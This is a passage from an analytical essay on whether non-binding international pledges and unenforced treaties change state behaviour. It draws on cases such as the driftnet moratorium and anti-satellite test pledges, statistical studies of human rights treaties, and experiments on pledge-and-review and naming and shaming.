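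Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia had about 1,794 nonstrategic warheads, a slightly broader category, in March 2026. That would be 85 to 92 per cent fewer than in 1991. Much of the fall probably had other causes, such as ageing warheads and the collapse of the Soviet economy. Even the present figure is uncertain. The Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* still cites the same group's earlier estimate of 1,477. The group raised it largely because an American commander had published a higher total, not because anyone had seen new weapons.

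Some of the withdrawal may also soon be reversed. Belarus sent its Soviet tactical weapons back to Russia by July 1992, but a nuclear storage site there now appears nearly complete. Russia does seem to be honoring one part of the pledge, since Kristensen and colleagues have seen no sign that it normally keeps nuclear warheads on its shorter-range launchers. Arms Control Today's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* quotes a senior US official who in February 2026 called Russia's lead in tactical weapons an "intolerable disadvantage".

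### Driftnets

*United Nations General Assembly Resolution 44/225* (1989) noted that driftnets on the high seas could be 48 kilometres long or more. Environmental groups and Pacific island states wanted to stop this kind of fishing because the nets also killed dolphins, seabirds and unwanted fish. On 20 December 1991, the Assembly adopted its *Resolution on Large-Scale Pelagic Driftnet Fishing* (1991) without a vote, asking states to put a worldwide moratorium into full effect by the end of 1992.

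The main fleets came from Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, so the United States gave up very little under the moratorium, and it co-sponsored later resolutions. Ships could hide in a large ocean, but once a patrol aircraft found one, a breach was fairly easy to recognize because a net of that length is hard to mistake.

Large-scale driftnetting in the South Pacific stopped before the date set in 1989, as the UN General Assembly acknowledged in the preamble to its 1991 resolution. According to EBSCO's encyclopedia entry on the ban, most nations were honouring it a year after the resolution, though compliance varied. De Jonge Oudraat and Simmons also recorded high compliance. Some fleets carried on, particularly in the Mediterranean, and the UN General Assembly (1996), in *Large-scale pelagic drift-net fishing*, was still urging full implementation four years after the deadline. The moratorium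 remains in place, and the Assembly still reaffirms it in its fisheries resolutions.

The evidence on compliance is partly self-reported. For a report in 1996, the UN Secretary-General collected statements from governments, including one from Colombia that it did no such fishing and supported the moratorium. There is also reason not to credit the resolution with the whole result, because in November 1992 the US Congress authorised trade sanctions against countries whose vessels kept using driftnets on the high seas. Japan had much more to lose from restricted access to the American market than from scrapping one kind of net. The resolution let the United States claim to be upholding a standard for everyone when it threatened these sanctions.

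### Anti-satellite missile tests

In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile and left a large cloud of debris in orbit. On 18 April 2022 the United States promised not to carry out destructive tests of this type. They are called direct-ascent tests because the missile flies straight up from the ground, a ship or an aircraft. Satellite operators and specialist groups had wanted such a limit, but no mass campaign had called for one. The Pentagon strongly supported the promise, according to Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium*.

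The United States had good reason to, because it depends on satellites more than any other country and debris stays in orbit for years. China's 2007 anti-satellite test created over 3,500 trackable pieces, and more than 2,500 were still in orbit 18 years later. The United States had not destroyed a satellite since 2008, and SatNews' *Secure World Foundation Applauds U.S. Government Policy Regarding ASAT Testing* (2022) describes the pledge as confirming an implicit policy since then. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) pointed out that the wording would still let the United States test an anti-satellite weapon against a simulated target.

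Breaches would be easy to see, since anyone with good radar can follow the debris and many can detect the launch. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (2022) quotes tweets in which American officials called the commitment "verifiable and attributable by many parties."

In December 2022 the General Assembly encouraged all states to refrain from destructive anti-satellite missile tests. The vote was 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions (SpaceNews, 2023). China and Russia voted against, and India abstained. By about 2025, only 38 governments, including the United States, had themselves promised not to conduct such tests. Only the United States, China, India and Russia have ever destroyed a satellite in one (Arms Control Today, *Seven Countries Join ASAT Test Ban*, 2022), so the United States is the only one of the 38 that gave up something it had done before.

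No state is known to have carried out another destructive test in the four years after Russia's, but this is weak evidence of an effect. Arms Control Today counts 16 destructive anti-satellite tests of all kinds since 1968, or about one every three and a half years. If tests came at random at that rate, about 30 per cent of four-year periods would have none.

### Pressure, cost and visibility

| Commitment | Who pressed for it | What it asked | Cost to the great powers | Could others see a breach? | What followed |
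|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Declaration, 1948 | Smaller states and civic groups | Respect for a wide range of rights | High if they complied | Sometimes | Two covenants in 1966, widespread breaches |
| Test moratorium, 1958 | Scientists and a worldwide public campaign | No nuclear tests | High | Yes in the air, often not underground | Kept for 34 months, then broken; partial treaty in 1963 |
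| Orbit resolution, 1963 | Mexico and the two superpowers | No nuclear weapons in orbit | Low | Partly | Treaty in 1967, no known breach |
| Nuclear withdrawals, 1991–92 | The US president | Withdraw or destroy most tactical weapons | Low for the US, higher for Russia | Mostly not | US completed its part, Russia only some |
| Driftnet moratorium, 1991 | Environmental groups and Pacific states | No large driftnets on the high seas | Low | Usually | High compliance, helped by threats of US sanctions |
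| Anti-satellite pledges, since 2022 | US government and space specialists | No destructive missile tests | Low for the US | Yes | 38 states joined; China, Russia and India did not |

Public pressure is the poorest guide to which commitments the great powers kept. Campaigners pushed hard for the Universal Declaration, the test moratorium and the driftnet ban, and only the driftnet ban was largely kept. The other three commitments began with governments and specialists, and have done better. This is because people campaign against things that governments want to go on doing, not because campaigns backfire. There was no need to campaign against orbiting bombs, for example, because neither superpower planned to build them. Campaigns can get a declaration adopted, as the 1814 petitions against the slave trade helped to do, without making it any easier to keep.

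How easily others could check compliance predicts somewhat better which declarations great powers kept, but there are clear exceptions. The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in 1961 in full view of other states, and announced the tests in advance. The United States dismantled warheads after 1991 even though Russia could not count them.

The kept and broken declarations differ most clearly in how much sacrifice they required. The great powers kept the promises that required little and broke the two that required a lot. The withdrawals of 1991 are the most useful test, because both sides made similar promises at almost the same time. The United States had little further use for the weapons it gave up, and it finished its withdrawals. Russia had weaker conventional forces and more targets close to its borders, and it stopped partway. The anti-satellite pledges show the same pattern in who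 signed, since the country with the most satellites to protect led the way and its rivals stayed out.

Rating how hard a promise was to keep risks circular reasoning, because a promise can look easy once a government has kept it. In the space cases, some evidence predates the promises. American officials had said in 1962 that they had no plan for orbital bombs, and the United States had gone 14 years without destroying a satellite. The evidence is less clear for Russia's tactical weapons. A different researcher might have rated that promise as easy to keep, because in 1991 the country could hardly afford to guard them.

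What a government gives up by keeping a commitment can also change. If it kept the commitment because it was giving up little, it may stop when it would have to give up more. Russia has lost many conventional weapons in Ukraine, and Kristensen and colleagues expect this to make its tactical nuclear weapons at least as important to it as before. A nuclear weapon in orbit was of little use in 1963, when there were few satellites. It would threaten far more of them now, and Russia depends less on satellites than the United States does.

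If great powers mainly kept the promises that demanded little of them, the best-kept promises probably changed their behavior least, as Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued about easy treaties. The anti-satellite pledges fit this pattern closely. Promises with a mixed record are more likely to have had larger effects. The superpowers went more than two years without a nuclear test, though they made up for it later. Bush's announcement drew a Soviet response in eight days. A treaty on the same weapons would have taken years to negotiate and might have come too late, because the Soviet Union dissolved less than three months after that response.

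Visibility seems to matter more for what happens after a breach. When a breach is hard to see, other states cannot respond quickly or be sure that it has not happened. The United States responded to the Soviet tests of September 1961 within two weeks, and within two years the three powers had signed a treaty banning the tests that each could detect. By contrast, nobody could confirm what Russia had done with its tactical weapons, and American officials were still arguing about it three decades later.

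Making a promise legally binding does not remove these problems. The Soviet Union secretly violated the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of breaking the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and left the treaty in 2019. Russia denied the charge, but debris from strikes on Ukraine has since confirmed that Russia used the missile in question. When New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026, Russia indicated that it would keep to the limits for the time being, though it no longer had a legal duty to. The United States had rejected Russia's offer of a mutual promise.

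### A declaration that left little trace

Six hand-picked cases cannot show how often declarations succeed. All six are famous enough that people have written about what happened next, and three of them led to treaties or grew out of earlier agreements. Declarations that changed nothing tend to drop out of the record, so any list drawn from memory will make declarations look more effective than they are. With so few cases, choosing one or two different ones could also have changed the ranking of cost, visibility and pressure.

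The General Assembly adopted the Declaration on the Establishment of a New International Economic Order without a vote on 1 May 1974, at a special session that developing countries had called for. They wanted better prices for their raw materials, control over foreign companies and the right to nationalise their own resources. In December the Assembly adopted a charter on the same themes by 120 votes to 6, with 10 abstentions. The United States, Britain and West Germany were among the six that voted against it.

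Shelton cites both texts as examples of attempts to change economic law that were highly contentious and "not always entirely successful". That verdict is mild, since rich countries never accepted the central demands on prices and no general treaty followed. The texts could become customary law only if states followed them in practice, and the states whose conduct mattered most did not intend to. The declaration had a large majority behind it and breaches were easy to see, but it would have been expensive for the countries that had to carry it out.

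Surveys of declarations cannot solve the problem of selection without also following up the results. *A Commitment to Civilians* (Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, 2019) reviewed political declarations on armed conflict to help campaigners draft a new one. It covers several that few people outside the field would recognise, such as the 2006 Geneva Declaration and the 2010 Oslo Commitments, both on reducing armed violence. It asserts that such texts shape what states do, but it compares only their wording. To find out how often declarations work, researchers would need to start from a full list, including those nobody now cites, and check what each signatory did afterwards.

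## Statistical studies of unenforced commitments

Researchers have used statistics to study human rights treaties much more often than non-binding declarations. These treaties are legally binding, but other states rarely enforce them. Governments join on different dates, and annual reports describe how each one treats its citizens, so researchers can compare members with non-members over many years.

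### How researchers estimate the effect of a promise

The simplest method is to compare countries that joined with countries that did not, but it can give the wrong answer when the two groups already differed before joining. Suppose researchers score every country's use of torture from 1 (very little) to 5 (a great deal). In 2000, the countries that joined a treaty in 1990 average 2.0 and the others average 3.0, which would make the treaty look effective. In 1989, however, the averages were 2.1 and 3.3, so the members improved by only 0.1 while the non-members improved by 0.3.

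Comparing changes is better, but it assumes that both groups would have changed at the same rate without the treaty, and a few civil wars in one group could make that assumption false. Researchers therefore use regression to estimate how a country's score varies with treaty membership after allowing for its score the year before and for factors such as wealth, democracy, population and war. They may also allow for lasting differences between countries and for changes that affect every country in the same year.

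The result is correct only if the researchers have accounted for everything that influences both whether a government joins a treaty and how it behaves. Sincere governments, for example, may be more likely both to join and to behave well, and nobody can measure sincerity, so treaties can still look more effective than they are. But if governments join because of pressure over worsening abuses, the treaty will seem to have caused those abuses.

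### Human rights treaties with weak enforcement

Hathaway's *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002) covers 166 countries and nearly forty years, with data on genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and the share of women in parliament. The treaties on these subjects relied heavily on governments to report on themselves, and 71 per cent of the states that had joined UN human rights treaties were late with at least one report.

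In a simple comparison, treaty members had somewhat better records than non-members. For torture there was almost no difference, and Hathaway notes that members of the Torture Convention included Algeria, China and Turkey, all with well-documented abuses. When she controlled for other influences, none of the treaties she tested was reliably associated with better conduct across member states as a whole, and several were associated with worse. But some of these negative results depended on her method. The result for the Genocide Convention was statistically significant only if she controlled for lasting differences between countries, and the result for the Torture Convention only if she did not.

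Among full democracies, countries that had joined the relevant treaties had better records than expected on genocide, civil liberties and women in parliament, but a worse record on torture. The benefit could be very small. In one version of the analysis, each year since joining the women's treaty was associated with a fall of about 0.04 percentage points in the share of men in parliament, before counting any carry-over from one year to the next.

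Hathaway suggests that joining a treaty lets a government take a public position and get credit for it. If few people check whether the government follows through, joining can even relieve the pressure for real change. She contrasts this with an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting certain foreign payments. Information on compliance with that rule is easy to get, and Beth Simmons had found that accepting it affected how governments behaved. But selection may explain that result too. Jana von Stein reanalysed the case in 2005, allowing for unobserved reasons to accept the rule, and concluded that the commitment itself did little to constrain governments.

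The most useful comparison in Hathaway's data may be between the Torture Convention and its optional Article 21, under which a state agrees to let other members file complaints against it. The table covers countries that scored at least 6 out of 10 for democracy.

| Level of torture | Joined the convention | Accepted complaints under Article 21 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (least) | 49% | 42% |
| 2 | 60% | 33% |
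| 3 | 47% | 18% |
| 4 | 40% | 8% |
| 5 (most) | 51% | 2% |

Joining the convention was almost no guide to how much a country tortured, but accepting complaints under Article 21 was a fairly good one. This fits the argument that a promise is informative only if insincere governments are reluctant to make it. There is no sign that accepting complaints also reduced torture. Hathaway found no significant difference across countries as a whole once she allowed for other influences, so the governments that accepted complaints seem to have been better behaved already.

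### The paradox of empty promises

Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005), in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, tested whether treaties and campaigners have opposite effects on repression. They rated 153 countries from 1976 to 1999 on a five-point scale of murder, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment. They then estimated how repression varied with how many of six core UN human rights treaties a country had joined, and with how many international non-governmental organisations (NGOs) its citizens belonged to.

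More treaties were associated with more repression, and more links to NGOs with less. The table gives the estimated probability that an otherwise average country practised "widespread" repression, the middle level of the scale.

| Type of country | No treaties | Six treaties |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy without NGO links | 21% | 33% |
| Democracy with strong NGO links | 14% | 26% |
| Autocracy without NGO links | 32% | 46% |
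| Autocracy with strong NGO links | 24% | 37% |

Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui argue that governments join human rights treaties for appearances and then use their membership to deflect criticism. Iraq, for example, had joined five of the six core UN human rights treaties by 1994, when Amnesty International described its repression as extreme and systematic. But the treaties also help make human rights a legitimate demand, which campaigners can use against the same governments.

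They present the similar results for democracies and autocracies as evidence that this happens everywhere. But they calculated both sets of figures from one model, which assumes that a treaty has the same underlying effect in every kind of state, so the similarity follows largely from that assumption.

The treaty estimate also depends on how they account for time. It was −0.069 in their main model, where a negative number means more repression. It shrank to −0.043 when they allowed for the end of the Cold War. When they allowed for each year separately, in a model that also left out the previous year's repression, it was −0.034 and no longer distinguishable from zero. Much of the apparent harm may therefore arise because countries happened to be joining more treaties while monitors were recording more abuse.

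### Changing standards of reporting

The second trend may partly reflect better monitoring. Most repression scores come from people who rate each country after reading the annual reports of the US State Department and Amnesty International. Suppose a government tortures 100 people in 1980 and monitors learn of 20 of them. By 1999 it tortures 80, but monitors have better sources and learn of 40. Torture has fallen by a fifth, but the recorded number has doubled. Countries rarely leave human rights treaties, so the number they belong to also rises over time, and better reporting can show up in a regression as a harmful effect of the treaties.

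In one of Hathaway's analyses, countries whose governments had collapsed seemed to hold fairer trials than expected, which is a sign of bad data. She suspects that the State Department had trouble collecting information during the collapse, so these countries' scores were too high.

To check for reporting bias, Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui chose 15 countries at random and compared the State Department's reports on each from three years before it joined the Torture Convention, the year it joined, and three years after. They found no consistent increase in the space given to torture. This is some evidence that joining does not itself attract more scrutiny, although 15 countries is a small sample. The comparison does not rule out that standards gradually tightened for all countries over several decades.

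Christopher Fariss, an American political scientist, tried to correct for such tightening in 2014. He combined scores based on annual reports with records of mass killings and executions, which researchers can revise as new evidence emerges. In his model, he let the standard behind the annual reports change over time but assumed the standard behind the killing records stayed the same. On the corrected measure, respect for human rights had improved over the previous few decades, and joining the Torture Convention was associated with better conduct instead of worse.

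The correction depends on that assumption. If governments moved from killing opponents to torturing and imprisoning them, the model could show a general improvement when only the method had changed. A better measure also does not remove selection bias, because governments that were already improving may have been more willing to join. Fariss's result is strong evidence against the claim that treaties make repression worse, but weaker evidence that they reduce it.

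### Where domestic courts and groups can use a treaty

In her 2009 book on human rights treaties, Simmons asked where people could use a treaty against their own government. Because governments choose whether to join, she looked for influences on joining that should not affect conduct directly, such as how many neighbouring countries had joined. She found the clearest improvements in countries partly democratic or moving towards democracy. After joining the Torture Convention, for example, these countries tended to torture less, while stable autocracies changed little.

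Her explanation is that people in stable democracies already have most of the protections a treaty offers, and people in harsh autocracies cannot safely demand them. People in countries between these extremes have something to gain and some chance of winning it, especially if the courts are reasonably independent. The weakness of her method is that a country's neighbours may influence both its conduct and its decision to join. A wave of democracy across a region, for example, could easily affect both.

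In a 2022 synthesis in *PNAS*, Steven Hoffman and colleagues reviewed 224 studies of treaties on all subjects and pooled the results of the 82 they judged to be of higher quality. They concluded that treaties had mostly failed to produce their intended effects, except in trade and finance. In other fields, enforcement was the only feature under negotiators' control that seemed able to improve the results.

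This agrees with the poor results for human rights treaties, but the two findings rest partly on the same evidence, and any bias in the original studies carries over into the synthesis. The finding on enforcement may also partly reflect selection, since governments accept penalties more readily in treaties they expect to comply with.

### Applying these results to declarations

Nearly all of this research concerns binding treaties, but it is still relevant because a government that has joined an unenforced treaty is in much the same position as one that has endorsed a declaration. It can break its promise without facing sanctions, and outsiders may not notice. A declaration probably influences conduct less than a treaty with the same content, so weak results for treaties are a reason to expect little from declarations.

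But the comparison fails in several ways, some of which favour declarations. Reciprocity does little to make states comply with human rights treaties, but it may help a declaration on weapons, since rivals can respond in kind. Non-binding texts may also contain stricter commitments than a treaty would, and Shelton adds that in many cases the alternative to a non-binding text would have been no text at all. In those cases, whether the declaration was worth having does not depend on whether a treaty would have worked better.

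Declarations give people much weaker grounds to sue than treaties do, so part of what Simmons found may not apply to them. Signing a declaration also usually takes less domestic work than ratifying a treaty, so it probably reveals even less about a government's intentions.

These studies are also hard to repeat on declarations. When the UN General Assembly adopts a text for all its members at once, researchers may have no obvious group of non-signatories for comparison. Even if some states stay out, the text may influence them anyway. Hathaway accepts that treaties could improve conduct among members and non-members alike, and a comparison of the two groups would miss this effect.

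### Direct tests of non-binding goals

The closest recent test is *When Do Aspirational Goals Matter?*, a 2025 working paper on environmental goals by Benveniste, Moravcsik and Oppenheimer. They started with a list of 696 international environmental agreements, which they believe is complete, and so avoided the bias of studying only famous cases. They looked for specific, ambitious goals that were not legally binding, and removed agreements that also set binding targets for the same purpose. That left 93 agreements on 18 issues, of which eight were regional or global enough to compare with climate change.

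In five of the eight, they found no costly policy change that the goal could have caused. These were fisheries, plant pests, desertification, smoke haze in South-East Asia, and climate change before the 2015 Paris Agreement. Indonesia, the most important country for the 2002 haze agreement, did not ratify it until 2014. Governments did change policy on oil discharged from ships, but most of the work on discharge limits came before the goal, and an American threat to act alone explains much of the rest.

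Acid rain and the ozone layer were the only issues on which a goal might have mattered. In 1979 several dozen states agreed to try to reduce cross-border air pollution. Europe's emissions of the gases that cause acid rain fell by 45 per cent between 1980 and 1994, but most West European governments had committed to large cuts before negotiating any detailed rules. Britain held out until the late 1980s. The goal may have helped British campaigners a little, but the government had other reasons to move, since the miners' strike had ended, North Sea gas offered an alternative to coal, and the Green Party was gaining votes.

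The United States and several other countries had acted against ozone-depleting chemicals in aerosol sprays years before the first international agreement on ozone in 1985. The large worldwide cuts came under a legally binding 1987 protocol that also restricted trade. Benveniste and colleagues think the goal could have helped win over Britain in 1988, but new measurements of ozone loss were alarming people at the same time. They conclude that goals mostly encouraged governments that already wanted to act, and sometimes brought in one or two more.

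Their method may miss some successes. They excluded 111 agreements that combined a goal with binding targets, because they could not have separated the effects. If an earlier, softer goal had helped to produce those targets, they would not have counted it as a success. Some of the goals they kept, such as a promise to "combat desertification", are also much vaguer than a limit of 1.5°C on global warming. All of the goals are in treaties, so the study does not quite test free-standing declarations.

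The evidence on other non-binding texts is mostly about compliance. Shelton's comparative project, discussed earlier, consisted of case studies and did not estimate effects. Daniel Ho's (2002) study of the Basel Accord on bank capital is statistical, but the findings Shelton reports from it also concern compliance rather than effects. Of the factors Ho examined, democracy best predicted which countries implemented the accord, and concern for reputation also mattered.

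### Cover for governments or leverage for critics

These researchers agree that conditions inside a country matter, but they disagree about which ones. Hathaway found better results for full democracies, but these mostly disappeared when she included weaker democracies, where Simmons found the clearest gains. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui emphasise links to NGOs, but repressive governments often stop their citizens from joining such groups, so the links may partly result from better conduct. Their count also includes all NGOs, not only those that work on human rights.

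Researchers disagree more sharply about whether an empty promise is harmful. If it gives a government cover, foreign criticism should ease after the government joins a treaty, and repression should then increase. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui measured the repression but not the criticism. They acknowledge that they cannot tell whether joining encouraged governments to repress more or just failed to stop countries that were already getting worse. These gaps, together with Fariss's correction, make the evidence that such promises provide cover rather weak.

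The evidence that empty promises help critics later is also incomplete, partly because the data cover too short a period. The Torture Convention came into force in 1987, so a study that ends in 1999 can follow its members for at most twelve years. A government might escape some criticism at first and face stronger opposition later, and these data would mainly capture the first stage.

Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui cite Daniel Thomas's 2001 study of the Helsinki Final Act, which the Soviet Union and its allies signed in 1975. Thomas argues that the act's human rights promises were largely empty when the governments made them, but that activists used them to press for political change over the following years. This is better evidence about declarations than any of the treaty studies, because the Final Act was non-binding. But it is one well-known case, so it doesn't show how many other empty promises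 never had any effect.

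## Experiments on pledges and public reaction

Statistical studies cannot easily separate the effect of a promise from the intentions of the governments that made it. In an experiment, researchers decide at random who hears about a promise or faces criticism for breaking it. With enough participants, the groups should be alike on average in everything else, including sincerity. But the participants are usually students playing for small sums or citizens answering questions about imaginary events.

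### A game of pledge and review

Under the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change, each country sets its own target for cutting emissions and faces no penalty for missing it, but other countries review its progress. Earlier experiments had found that people respond to approval and disapproval even when no money depends on it. In theory, however, a review with no material consequences should not affect behaviour, as the economist Barrett (2015) noted in a presentation.

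*An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2016) reports an experiment with 195 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany, who played in groups of five. Each student had 5 black chips worth €0.10 each and 15 red chips worth €1 each. They could keep or contribute each chip, and each contributed chip paid €0.05 to every member of the group. If the group contributed 50 or fewer of its 100 chips, every member lost €20. Above 50, each extra chip cut the probability of that loss by 2 percentage points, reaching zero at 100. Each student also had €19 that could cover losses but could not buy chips.

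The group had only 25 black chips, so it could not avoid disaster without red ones. Once the group has passed 50 chips, giving another red chip costs a student €1. Each of the five members, including her, receives €0.05 and has an expected loss smaller by 2 per cent of €20, or €0.40. The chip therefore brings the group €2.25 in total but leaves her €0.55 worse off. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, as a student earned €24 if everyone gave everything but only €14.50 if everyone kept everything.

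The game had three steps:

1. Each student proposed a target for the group, and the median proposal became the target.
2. Each student announced a pledge.
3. The students contributed in two rounds, and saw what the others had given in the first round before the second began.

Neither the target nor the pledges were binding. In three of the four versions, the students also graded one another from 1 ("very good") to 6 ("insufficient"), after the pledges, between the two rounds, or at the end. The grades had no effect on payments.

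In every version, the average pledge fell short of the target, and the average contribution fell short of the pledge. Reviews clearly raised the targets in two of the three versions and probably raised the pledges in all three. They had less effect on contributions, which rose most, by 19 per cent, when the students graded each other at the end. That increase lowered the average risk of disaster from 84 to 62 per cent. Even if reviews had no effect, chance would produce a difference this large about one time in nine. But with only nine or ten groups in each version, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect.

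The students gave each other lower grades for breaking promises, but this did little to change contributions. Before anyone had contributed, students who pledged more got better grades. When they graded each other at the end, a student who had pledged more got a worse grade than one who had contributed the same amount but pledged less.

All the groups made pledges, so the experiment measures what a review adds and not what pledging achieves by itself. Barrett and Dannenberg could only compare the pledges of groups that did well with those of groups that did badly:

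| Chips the group contributed | Groups | Average target | Average total pledge | Free riders per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 or more | 11 | 93.6 | 91.4 | 0.09 |
| Between 50 and 75 | 22 | 91.4 | 84.6 | 0.41 |
| 50 or fewer | 6 | 85.3 | 74.5 | 1.66 |

When a student gave five chips or fewer in the first round, which counts here as free riding, others tended to give less in the second. Students who pledged little almost always gave little, but those who pledged a lot only sometimes gave a lot, so a high pledge was weak evidence of good intentions.

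The weak result for reviews may depend on the experiment's design. Another laboratory version of pledge and review, based on a model of bargaining, increased efficiency in every setting tested, probably because players willing to cooperate could find out how cooperative their partners were without taking a risk.

### When players know where disaster begins

The students in the Magdeburg game did not know how many chips they needed, because a computer wheel picked a threshold between 50 and 100 after they had finished. Knowing it in advance would have changed their incentives. Suppose the threshold is known to be 75 and each of the five students plans to give 15 chips, 5 black and 10 red. A student who gives nothing keeps €10.50 but causes a loss of €20. She does better to contribute as long as she expects the others to, which makes this an assurance game. Everyone giving nothing is also stable,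 because nobody can reach 75 alone, so a credible pledge could determine which outcome the group reaches.

Students playing closely related games behaved much as this reasoning predicts. They nearly always avoided disaster when they knew the threshold, even if they were unsure how bad the disaster would be, but cooperation collapsed when they did not know it. This suggests that a declaration has a better chance of working if governments agree on where a danger begins as well as that it exists. However, the students could trust the threshold because the experimenters had set it, while governments have to rely on disputed evidence, which some benefit from disputing.

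Dannenberg and three co-authors later asked more than 800 diplomats and scientists registered for UN climate conferences about naming and shaming, the public criticism of countries that fall short. According to UC San Diego's *Naming and shaming can be effective to get countries to act*, 77 per cent supported using the Paris Agreement's reporting system to compare countries' efforts, and 57 per cent expected a substantial effect. The respondents knew the negotiations well, but their answers were opinions, and some had spent decades on the process they were judging.

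### How a pledge changes what voters want

Tingley and Tomz (2019), in *International commitments and domestic opinion*, tested whether an unenforced promise can change public opinion. In late 2018 they asked 2,230 American adults to imagine the near future. Some read that the United States had joined the Paris Agreement and pledged to cut emissions by 25 per cent, and the others that it had refused to join. All of them then chose between a 25 per cent cut, which would add $32 a month to a household's energy costs, and a 10 per cent cut, which would add $10.

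| Choice | Support without a pledge | Support with a pledge |
|---|---|---|
| 25% cut over no action | 64% | 78% |
| 25% cut over 10% cut | 36% | 65% |
| 10% cut over no action | 74% | 75% |

The pledge mattered most when people chose between keeping it with a larger cut and making a smaller, cheaper one. It raised support for the larger cut from a minority to a clear majority. The effect was similar across parties, at 29 points among Democrats, 31 among independents and 26 among Republicans. But in a second experiment with 1,574 people, when the cost of the larger cut rose to $128 a month, only 45 per cent preferred it to the smaller one, even after a pledge.

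A third experiment, with 1,248 people, varied the size of the pledge. When the government had promised only a 10 per cent cut, 28 per cent of respondents preferred the 25 per cent cut to the 10 per cent one, compared with 36 per cent when it had promised nothing. This is some evidence for the displacement argument, since a modest promise made a modest policy look sufficient. Promising too much also reduced support for the 25 per cent cut. After a pledge of 30 per cent, which neither policy would meet, it was 57 per cent instead of 65.

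### Shaming a government that keeps part of its promise

Respondents in these experiments chose what the government should do next. Tingley and Tomz, in *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, asked instead how people judge a government that has already acted. They told 2,884 Americans that the United States had pledged to cut emissions by 25 per cent and had then passed laws to cut them by 25 per cent, by 5 per cent or not at all. Half also read that many foreign countries had said the United States should be ashamed of itself.

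| What the government did | Approval without shaming | Approval with shaming |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17% | 16% |
| 5% cut | 64% | 42% |
| 25% cut | 73% | 70% |

Shaming reduced support for a government that had done a fifth of what it promised and would otherwise have got most of the credit. It had little effect on a government that had kept its promise, or on one that had done nothing, perhaps because approval of the latter was already too low to fall much further.

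Among 1,000 voters who match the sample, 640 would approve of the government if it made the small cut and nobody criticised it. If foreign governments shamed it, 420 would approve, a fall of 22 percentage points, or about a third of those who would otherwise have approved. If the government kept its promise in full and escaped criticism, 730 would approve. That is 90 more than if it made the small cut without being criticised, and 310 more than if it made the small cut and foreign governments shamed it.

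People who disapprove of a policy may still vote for the government, though. Suppose that without the criticism the government would win by 505 votes to 495. If one in twenty of the 220 people it disappointed switches to the opposition, it loses 11 votes and is defeated by 506 to 494. If only one in a hundred switches, it loses about 2 votes and still wins. The survey cannot show which rate is closer to the truth. Tingley and Tomz accept that the effects might have been smaller if they had asked about particular politicians, whom people judge on many other things.

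Governments can reduce the damage from shaming by responding to it. When the government in the story apologised and promised to do better, it lost 8 points instead of 22. When it told other countries to stop meddling, it lost 16. Defiance reduced the damage among Republicans and independents but increased it among Democrats. Morse and Pratt (2022), in *Strategies of Contestation*, propose that leaders consider such differences when choosing a response, and try to protect the part of their image that their own supporters value. Apologies are also easy to abuse, and Tingley and Tomz did not test how long people would keep accepting them if the government never made the larger cut.

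Who did the shaming made little difference. In a further experiment with 2,878 people in January 2021, the government lost between 13 and 19 points whether the criticism came from allies, other countries or both, with no consistent pattern. Studies of human rights have found that criticism from allies works better, so this result may be particular to climate change.

### Binding and non-binding commitments

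To isolate the effect of legal force, researchers would have to describe the same promise to two groups and tell only one that it was binding. Tingley and Tomz came close in their first pledge experiment, which concerned penalties rather than legal force. They told a randomly chosen group of respondents that the Paris Agreement sets no legal or economic penalties for breaking a promise, and didn't tell the rest. This information made no difference to the answers. People may have cared about keeping promises whether or not anyone would enforce them, or they may have already assumed there were no penalties.

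Other evidence suggests that a text can move opinion without legal force. *Preferences and Compliance with International Law*, by Chilton and Linos, reviews experiments in which respondents learn what international law or an international body requires. In two of them, Linos told Americans that the United Nations recommended a policy. The recommendations created no legal duty, but support rose by 24 points for universal health insurance, in a sample of 2,030, and by 27 points for paid maternity leave, in a sample of 1,291. Those shifts are larger than any in the review's treaty experiments. However, the topics differ too much for a fair comparison, since opinions on torture, a common topic in the treaty experiments, are harder to change.

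Precise wording may move public opinion more than giving outside bodies a role. In an experiment on torture with 6,101 Americans, a precisely worded agreement moved opinion against the practice by 8 points, while an agreement that gave a role to outside bodies moved it by 5. A declaration can be worded as precisely as an agreement.

It is less clear why people respond. Chilton asked 1,859 Americans about solitary confinement and told some of them that it violated treaties the United States had signed. Support for reform was 4 points higher among those told. They were no more likely than the others to call solitary confinement immoral or to say that honouring commitments was important, but they were more likely to think that their country was out of line with international standards. A non-binding declaration could give people the same impression.

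### Countries where the appeal backfires

Most of this research comes from the United States, and results elsewhere are less consistent. In the table, a positive number means opinion moved towards the international rule or body.

| Country | Sample | What respondents learned | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,817 | Torture would break international law | +6 |
| United States | 2,159 | The same, in a later experiment | +2, could be chance |
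| Pakistan | 614 | The UN was behind a women's rights proposal | +11 |
| India | 796 | Their government broke international law when repressing opponents | +8 |
| Argentina | 1,096 | The same | 0 |
| Israel | 1,292 | The same | −4 |
| Turkey | 1,292 | International law requires accepting more refugees | −6 |
| Kyrgyzstan | 1,000 | The International Criminal Court would investigate their own country | −10 |

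Chilton and Linos link the three negative results to places where international law was already a heated political issue and popular nationalist leaders opposed it. In Turkey, the backlash was strongest among less educated supporters of the ruling party. Experiments in calmer settings may therefore overstate how effective foreign criticism can be in a crisis, when governments are most likely to break a promise and have the most reason to present the criticism as an attack on the nation.

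### From survey answers to rival governments

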